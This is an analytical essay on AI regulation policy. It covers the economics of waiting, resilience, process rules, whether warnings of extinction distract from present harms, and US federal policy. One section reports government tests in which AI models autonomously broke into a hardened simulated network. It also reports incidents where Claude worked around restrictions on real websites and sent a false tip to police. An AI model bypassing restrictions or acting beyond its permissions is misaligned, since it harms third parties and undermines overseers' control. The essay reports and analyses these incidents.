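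A government that waits may also learn whether a risk is real. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero but research might settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement will reveal whether it is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid, in which case research might show whether the danger is real.

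A government that acts early may also write the wrong rules. Laws need categories, and the categories can outlast the technology they describe. A law might label all AI used in insurance "high-risk," even though one program decides claims and another only turns scanned forms into text. Or it might distinguish only between decisions with and without a human in the loop, which would discourage companies from developing better kinds of oversight that fit neither description. Narayanan and Kapoor offer these as reasons to write flexible rules, and they say governments don't have to choose between regulation and adoption. But flexible rules are easier to write once people have seen how companies use the technology.

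Finally, restrictions can deprive people of the benefits of AI. If a government bars the public from using a model that finds software flaws, people who would repair those flaws can't use it either. Google has already used language models to look for security problems in open-source software. Attackers with enough money could train their own models, so a restriction might hurt defenders more than attackers.

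This is a good objection to a long ban, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of progress makes it less persuasive against a short test. They argue that AI's benefits arrive slowly because people and organisations take years to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power. If AI follows the same course, releasing a model a month later will hardly change when most people benefit from it. Software repair may be an exception, since an attacker can exploit a flaw during that month.

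### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience* instead of restricting AI development. This means preparing for shocks so that they are less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe. An email filter that catches fraudulent messages works whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Controls on dangerous biological materials hinder terrorists whether they learned their methods from AI or the internet.

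Narayanan and Kapoor propose measures that they expect to help however AI develops. They want governments to protect institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press. They also want governments to build knowledge and skill by funding research on risks, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, and hiring technical experts. Their other proposals include setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report accidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

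The fourth group of policies is risky. It includes encouraging competition and the open release of models, so that no single company or regulator controls everything. They fear that if a few companies supplied all the models, one flaw would affect every product built on them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But they admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still adopt the policies, but cautiously, and have governments prepare to change course.

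Some of these policies are easy to reverse. A government with two regulators, for example, can merge them. Open release can't be reversed once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, so it is strange to recommend it on the grounds that we don't know enough to commit ourselves.

In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction." The warning also applies to their own forecast that people will remain in control of AI, which they call the median outcome without saying how likely the alternatives are. A policy of resilience is attractive partly because most of it doesn't rely on that forecast.

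### The option value of waiting

The *option value of waiting* is what someone gains by postponing a decision until they know more, provided the choice remains open. Two papers introduced the idea to environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could either preserve or develop. The planner can delay building on a wilderness but can't undo it, so waiting has an added advantage if people might later learn how much they value the wilderness. A planner who ignores this advantage and compares only today's best estimates will build too often. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

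*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets out three conditions that the result requires: the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the planner can expect to learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can learn anything. The result doesn't require the planner to dislike risk.

This condition is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that forecasts of extinction have no basis and don't expect that to change. If the probability will remain unknowable, waiting to learn it is pointless. Their best answer is that research can settle narrower questions, such as whether models deceive the people testing them, without producing a probability of extinction. That seems right, and it means a government should decide in advance which narrower findings would be enough for it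 to act, since it will never get the probability it might prefer to wait for.

The economists advise delaying actions that can't be undone. A legislature can repeal a safeguard, but companies won't get back the money they spent complying with it, and a start-up that closed because of it may not reopen. Those losses are a reason to wait. But sometimes failing to act is the irreversible choice, which Fisher and Hanemann (1986) call "the sin of omission rather than commission" in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*.

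Their example is a polluted lake. As sewage feeds the algae, the trout decline, and another fish may take their place. Cleaning up the water later may not bring the trout back. If a government controls the sewage now and learns that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it waits and the trout disappear, the knowledge comes too late to be useful. In this case, the possibility of learning more favours acting early, because acting early keeps both choices open.

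Irreversibility isn't a simple test, however. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. A patient's death while a useful medical program waits for approval is irreversible too. The comparison therefore has to account for how much each choice would destroy and how much of that people could replace.

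### How much damage would already be done

Suppose a government can remove a danger completely by acting now, at a cost of 10. The danger has a 10% chance of being real, in which case it would cause a loss of 200. If the government had to decide now and could never revisit the decision, it should act, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 20.

Now suppose it can wait a few years and find out for certain. If the danger isn't real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, the government pays 10 to act and also suffers a share *f* of the loss, which happened or became unavoidable while it waited. The expected cost of waiting is

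0.1 × (10 + 200f) = 1 + 20f

Waiting is better than acting now only if it costs less than 10, so *f*, the share of the damage that occurs in the meantime, has to be below 0.45. If no damage occurs, waiting costs 1 instead of 10, and the option value is 9. If a quarter of the damage occurs, waiting costs 6 and is still the better choice. If three-quarters occurs, waiting costs 16 and acting now is better.

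Two people can therefore agree on the probability, the size of the loss and the cost of a safeguard, yet disagree about whether to wait because they expect different amounts of damage to be locked in before anyone acts. Someone who thinks AI will first fail in small, visible ways expects *f* to be low. Someone who thinks a dangerous model would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it expects *f* to be close to 1.

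The result also depends on the size of the loss and the probability that the danger is real. If the loss were 2,000, the limit on *f* would fall to 0.045. If the loss were 200 but the danger had only a 1% chance of being real, waiting would be better even if all the damage were locked in. The wide range of forecasts is therefore a problem for both sides, because people who distrust high estimates of the probability have no better grounds for relying on low ones.

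The example also assumes that the truth always comes out. Suppose instead that a real danger becomes visible in time only half the time, and otherwise causes the full loss. Then even if *f* is zero whenever people notice it, waiting costs

0.1 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200) = 10.5

Waiting would cost slightly more than acting now. To justify waiting, the government would need at least a 53% chance of noticing the danger in time, so a government that wants to wait should spend money on improving its ability to detect the danger.

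### Rules that help people find out

Astronomers learned about the asteroid YR4 by observing it. Evidence about AI also has to be gathered, but people who say governments should wait for it often don't say who will gather it. In 2024, for instance, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on testing powerful models while calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science."

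Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring evidence before regulating can delay the evidence. AI companies hold much of the information outsiders would need and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, because an engineer's email about a flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. A government that won't regulate without evidence may therefore wait a long time if companies don't have to produce it.

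Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how developers go about their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to list ingredients on the label is a process rule. Lack of knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it's a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

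Much of the case for waiting doesn't apply to a duty to report incidents. Such a duty doesn't rely on any estimate of extinction risk, and a legislature can easily repeal it if the reports reveal little of importance. Narayanan and Kapoor also want accident reports and whistleblower protection, so the two sides hardly disagree on these rules.

Some process rules could delay releases, though. Filling in a registration form takes an afternoon, but an outside assessment before each release could take a month, which is the sort of delay Zuckerberg objects to. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do risk assessments. They accept that what companies report might lead to stricter rules later, but they don't see this as a defect, since lawmakers would then be acting on evidence.

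Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with tobacco and fossil fuel companies' campaigns to delay regulation. The tobacco comparison is a little unfair to people who doubt that AI will cause extinction. By 1965 doctors could point to many deaths from smoking, but there are no cases of AI causing extinction to study. Tobacco is a better comparison for the harms AI is already doing. Ozone depletion is closer to the speculative risks, because scientists predicted it before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to check.

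### Acting without a reliable probability

Governments have often acted on risks they couldn't measure. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published by Lawfare in 2024, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson gives climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about beliefs that reasonable people can reject would invalidate a great many existing laws. He admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in his examples, particularly pandemics, which have happened many times.

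Tokson also argues that the probability of extinction can be estimated. He would multiply the probabilities that people will build AI more capable than themselves, that it will act against their interests, and that it could then destroy or displace them. Each of these steps has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess, existing models sometimes pursue goals nobody intended, and more capable species have driven others extinct.

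This method helps people find where they disagree, but it doesn't give a precise answer. If reasonable guesses for each of three parts range from 10% to 90%, their product ranges from 0.1% to 73%. The method's main use is directing research, since evidence about one part can narrow the range even if the others remain uncertain.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus giving a personal view, defends stating probabilities on other grounds. It argues that stating them lets others check who has forecast AI progress well. This helps with predictions about next year's models, but it doesn't solve the problem of a forecaster who exaggerates only the probabilities of very rare events.

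Tokson recommends the *maximin* rule when good probabilities are unavailable. The rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating AI is slower economic growth and the worst result of not regulating it is extinction, maximin favours regulation. He would apply the rule only where there is a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, because otherwise people could use any frightening story to justify any law.

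But a race advocate can use maximin too. If a safeguard's worst outcome is that a totalitarian rival gains permanent control of the world, maximin no longer gives a clear answer, because disaster might follow whether or not the safeguard is adopted. People then have to compare how likely the disasters are, which maximin was supposed to avoid. Tokson has the stronger argument on whether the law may act before anyone can calculate a risk, but that doesn't show that it should act in every such case.

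### Delaying the technology instead of the safeguard

Waiting to learn more about AI's risks can also mean delaying its use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI if people learn about its dangers over time.

In their model, each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. There is a probability μ that the new technology has a disaster in store. If it does, the disaster has a constant chance λ of striking in each short period of time. When it strikes, each sector that has switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, so a better technology does more harm. A sector should switch only when

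current gain from switching > μλη × loss if it can't switch back

The loss includes the continuing damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and μ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. They assume damage of one to five times the affected sector's output. On these figures, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

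A technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly, because it would also do more damage if it went wrong. And when future gains are very large, missing a few early years of them matters less than protecting the rest. The result applies only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The exact figures deserve little weight because Acemoglu and Lensman chose the parameters for illustration, and they urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. They also assume that a disaster is equally likely to reveal itself however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using AI, then trying it in a few low-risk sectors becomes more valuable. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, and a race advocate could fairly object that a country that took 60 years to adopt AI would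 fall behind them. Policymakers would still have to weigh that disadvantage against the irreversible damage.

The model is most useful for showing that "wait and see" can mean two different things. For Acemoglu and Lensman, it means holding back the technology where it could do most harm, while people who want to postpone safeguards mean releasing the technology and delaying the rules. Both want to learn more before committing, but only the first approach keeps the damage small in the meantime.

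Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies will adopt a new technology too fast if they don't bear all the damage they cause. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt it and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They add that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the right policy. People who want AI to spread quickly therefore have a reason to want effective safeguards.

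### Winning first and fixing it later

Race advocates also argue for postponing action so that the country can win first and then deal with the dangers from a position of strength. Trump, for example, has said that winning will help manage the risks. On this view, waiting could be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything in the meantime, because the winner would have more money, better models and no rival close behind.

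The case for postponing action is plausible for some dangers. If AI gradually puts people out of work, a country that has grown rich from AI can afford to support them. Most of the damage could still be repaired at that point, although people who had lost years of work might consider their loss permanent.

Loss of control is different because the danger grows with the models' capability, and the race is to build the most capable models. In the example above, *f* would be the share of the damage that is already irreversible when the country wins. If the winning model is also the first that nobody can control, *f* is close to 1 and the country can repair almost none of the damage. The plan works only if the country wins before the danger arrives, and its supporters rarely explain why they expect that.

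Racing to win also conflicts with waiting to learn. A government that cancels tests to go faster loses some of the evidence that was supposed to guide its later decision. Either "we'll act when we know more" or "we'll act when we've won" is a consistent position, but they conflict when going faster means cutting the tests needed to learn more.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they saw no sign of governments rushing to adopt AI haphazardly to help their industries win. They expected accidents to hurt mainly the country that allowed them, which gives governments a reason to be careful. Their judgment excluded military AI, so it doesn't cover Hegseth's January 2026 order to deploy new models within 30 days of release, but that order closely resembles the rush they hadn't seen.

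### Dangers that people can now measure

Some dangers that were speculative when Narayanan and Kapoor published their book are no longer speculative. The clearest example is AI that can break into well-protected computer networks by itself.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. By December, two of OpenAI's models had beaten its hardest one, as the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute had hardened this network and hadn't planted any way in. Both models did original security research to break in, and they succeeded without help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had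 never succeeded.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended, and nobody was defending the network. So the result can't show how often an attack on a working company would succeed, or whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI helps defenders more than attackers. It does measure how well the models can attack an undefended network, which people could previously only argue about.

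The other case concerns what models do when nobody has asked them to cause harm. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

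In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable."

This could lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system that ignores limits will reveal the fault in minor tasks, long before anyone trusts it with important ones. Here the fault did appear while the stakes were low. But their argument also requires people to notice the fault. A false tip can go unnoticed for two months without doing much damage, but an intrusion into a power company's computers might do much more harm in that time.

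Neither report gives a probability of extinction or shows that people are about to lose control of AI. The institute's models attacked a network because testers told them to, so the result is evidence of their ability, but not of a tendency to misuse it. Claude's workarounds show a tendency to exceed limits, but not a plan to gain power or resist correction, and Anthropic could still cut off its access. In Tokson's terms, there is now better evidence about how capable AI is and whether it does what people intend, but still no direct evidence about whether an AI could defeat every attempt to stop it.

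Models defeated the institute's hardest network only eight months after first succeeding against its weak one. Legislatures often take longer than that to pass a bill. If METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months continues, a rule written for today's models but delayed by a year will apply to models that can complete software tasks ten times as long. A government that plans to act once the evidence is clear would need to draft the law, hire the testers and choose the threshold for action before the evidence is clear.

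## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

When a government drafts laws and hires testers for dangers that may never arrive, it uses time and money that it could spend on people whom AI is hurting now. Some critics think talk of human extinction has already deprived those people of attention, funding and legal protection. They also think such talk suits AI companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than their liability for a wrongful arrest. Philosophers call this the *distraction argument*.

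### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, which Gebru founded. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and that people and companies cause them.

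The ethicists quoted in Coldewey's (2023) *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* criticized *longtermism*, the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, because it "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today." They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products produce. They also denied that the race was unavoidable, calling it "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run." In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

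That May, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among them. The signatures from company leaders made critics more suspicious. In June, Nature's editors argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender then accused companies of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

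The suspicion about motives also applies to the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company can use the distraction argument to oppose tests of frontier models, just as it can use warnings of extinction to oppose rules on hiring software.

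Warnings of catastrophe could draw public attention, research funding or legislative effort away from present harms, and evidence about one of these doesn't settle the question for the others. Funding involves a more direct trade-off than public concern, because a voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, while money a foundation spends on one is unavailable for the other.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

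The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

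Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

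Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. It is adjusted because testing many hypotheses makes chance findings more likely.

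| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
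| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people. The exception was the rating of impact in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points, but this drop narrowly missed being statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

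The third study suggests that fall was a fluke. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on impact, calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. But only the second study had British participants, and it asked each person to rate a single statement, whereas people in the third study rated them all. Either difference might explain why the results differed.

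People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is strange if they took "existential" literally. A ten-point scale may be too short to show how much worse the end of humanity would be than a harm such as a biased hiring program.

In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, which can't show the effect of years of news coverage. Participants also had plenty of time to consider every danger. Much of the competition for attention happens earlier, when an editor chooses a front page or a committee chairman decides which hearing to hold. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors or lawmakers, and lawmakers don't have time to address every problem.

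Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and cited the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true." The experiments are good evidence against the claim about public attention, but they did not test the claims about money and law.

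The closest thing to a replication is still Hoes and Gilardi's own third study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, describes the wider question as contested. It contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms in a "visibility gap."

Some later work suggests that warnings of extinction don't hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners discuss nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. News coverage also leans towards tangible harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that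 journalists gave misuse and misinformation more prominence than academic papers on AI risk did.

### Money and researchers

The charge is more plausible for funding, because budgets are limited. A mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants, *AI safety funder bulletin*, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave the field $400 million in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. The figures for all the funders it lists add up to more than $500 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion in 2026, though many are guesses and some money is counted twice.

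Work on AI's present effects seems to get much less funding. In October 2025 ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. The coalition announced its first $18 million of grants in May 2026, according to the foundation's *Humanity AI grants $18 million to advance people-centered AI*. Other donors also fund such work, so the gap is smaller than these totals imply.

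But a large funding gap doesn't show that money was diverted from one field to the other. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. If its donors had never heard of extinction risk, they might have given more to global health and nothing to victims of wrongful arrest. The ten foundations also made their pledge more than two years after the extinction statement, so the warnings hadn't stopped them from funding other work on AI.

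A trade-off is easier to see inside an AI company. A researcher who spends a month testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon can't spend that month studying whether lonely teenagers become dependent on it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) looked at job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and found fewer research jobs on effects on society than on speculative dangers. The advertisements are weak evidence, however, because they come from a single day and don't show whom the companies would otherwise have hired.

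Published papers give little sign that research on AI safety has crowded out research on AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,874 papers only on safety, 2,959 only on ethics and 609 on both. They included two conferences devoted to ethics and left out preprints, which may have made safety research look smaller than it is.

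Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. They call this a schism. But they found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had done some work in both fields, so many researchers are interested in both even if they rarely collaborate across them.

### Whether lawmakers have been distracted

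Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction argument into four claims: talk of extinction increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist. For each claim, they ask whether the effect occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it took attention from present harms. They conclude the argument is largely unsupported.

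The best evidence for those who doubt that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms comes from US policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic dangers. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes around the time he vetoed one on testing powerful models. If lawmakers were too absorbed by extinction to deal with present harms, the testing bill should have become law and the deepfake bills should have failed.

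Still, these examples can't show what lawmakers would have done without the warnings. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, but readers can check the examples for themselves.

Loi and colleagues describe how the influence might work. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows people worried about extinction had access to an important office. To show that this access drew attention from present harms, they would also need to identify a measure on those harms that Heinrich neglected as a result.

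The charge of distraction would be hardest to answer if a single bill traded protection from present harms for protection from catastrophe. Suppose Congress required tests of frontier models and, in exchange, cancelled state rules on hiring software. Companies could present this as taking AI's dangers seriously, while rejected job applicants would lose their protection. People worried about extinction could refuse the exchange, though some might consider it a good one.

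### Rules that serve both concerns

Present harms and catastrophic risks from AI can have the same cause. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, describes a hospital system that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most but used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system underestimated how ill they were. Its designers had given it a goal that differed from what they wanted, which is also the basic worry about a misaligned superintelligence.

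Brauner and Chan, who helped organise the extinction statement, name competition and weak accountability as other shared causes. They propose independent audits, human oversight of important decisions, public monitoring of large amounts of computing power, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. They also admit that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

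Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) make a similar case for testing and liability in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Testers who try to make a model misbehave, known as *red teaming*, can look for racist answers and dangerous knowledge in the same exercise. Liability for injuries also encourages careful testing. Tokson and colleagues expect a practical benefit too, because a legislature can amend an existing AI law more easily than it can write a new one.

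These rules address both concerns only if lawmakers design them to. A test for deception won't reveal that a model prefers applicants with white-sounding names. A rule that applies only to frontier models would not have covered the system Michigan used to accuse people of benefit fraud, and an incident-reporting rule limited to events that kill many people would leave out wrongful arrests.

Liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. Someone who loses their savings can sue, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawsuits are therefore a weak deterrent against a disaster whose damages would be many times the company's assets, and nobody could collect damages for extinction. Lawmakers worried about the largest dangers need to require precautions as well.

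Reducing present harms may also make a later catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to politics and society can make other dangers worse. Loi and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which human rights abuses weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy can't cooperate with others against a global threat. The sequence is plausible, but they don't estimate its likelihood and say it needs empirical research.

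### Where the two groups still disagree

AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks matter, but Loi and colleagues object to making them the priority. They say that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives an expected loss that no present harm can match. Someone who reasons this way will put preventing extinction first, however many people software wrongly accuses today.

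Their objection is fair against the strongest forms of longtermism, but the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on future generations. With eight billion people alive, a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would prevent 80,000 expected deaths. Critics therefore have to dispute the estimate or the method, and Loi and colleagues dispute both. They share Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of such probabilities, and they don't think benefits elsewhere can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

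The groups can also want incompatible rules. Gebru and her co-authors asked companies to publish the design of their models so that outsiders could hold the companies accountable. Someone who fears that terrorists or a careless rival will copy a dangerous model may want those details kept secret. The groups could also disagree about restricting powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies, since that would create the kind of concentrated power the DAIR statement warned about.

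Even a shared testing programme has to choose what to work on first. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction argument, concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it might be nearly useless against a model that pursues its own goals.

### How the race argument works against both

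Advocates of winning the AI race can borrow arguments from both sides of this debate. Like Aschenbrenner, they can use warnings about superintelligence to make losing the race sound intolerable. Nature's editors therefore had a point that such warnings can encourage competition, although Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in AI investment. Race advocates can also borrow the critics' claim that loss of control is science fiction, which makes it easier to postpone safeguards against it.

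The House's 2025 moratorium on state AI rules would have blocked both those that protected job applicants and those that required developers to guard against catastrophe. Tokson and colleagues warn that lawmakers are unlikely to act while the people asking for regulation can't agree on why AI is dangerous.

Zuckerberg's complaint about a month's delay applies equally to a test for fraud and a test for deception. If people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe demanded their tests in consecutive months, a developer would be delayed by two months. Running both tests in the same month would halve the delay, and neither group would have to accept the other's view of which danger is worse.

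## How the US federal government has weighed the risks

No federal law requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it. President Biden came closest to such a rule in October 2023, with an executive order that covered safety, security and civil rights, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. It required companies that trained the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

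### Clearing away Biden's rules

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind any agency actions under Biden's order that obstructed this policy. The two dangers he named were ideological bias in AI systems and policies that hold American companies back. He gave no example of a model that Biden's order had delayed, and he didn't mention China, fraud or AI escaping human control.

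The reporting duty can't have slowed companies much, because they didn't need permission to release a model. It was also the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues recommend, so by dropping it Trump gave up some of the evidence that a policy of waiting would need.

Trump had the White House budget office revise Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI, but the new version kept some protection against present harm. The rules issued that April still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, including some that help decide who gets benefits.

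Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris in February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that regulation could kill a young industry. He also worried about small firms that couldn't afford to comply with Europe's privacy law, which is a problem more for app developers than for the companies that build frontier models. And he advised leaders to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules might protect it from competitors.

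The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on AI, which China signed. The declaration wasn't binding, so the United States gave up little by refusing except a chance to agree on something with China.

### State laws and the Action Plan

The ten-year ban on state AI laws passed the House in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Its supporters often pointed out that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year. That count is a poor measure of how much state laws slow AI development, since most bills never pass and many of these had nothing to do with frontier models. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban so that states regulating AI could lose federal broadband money.

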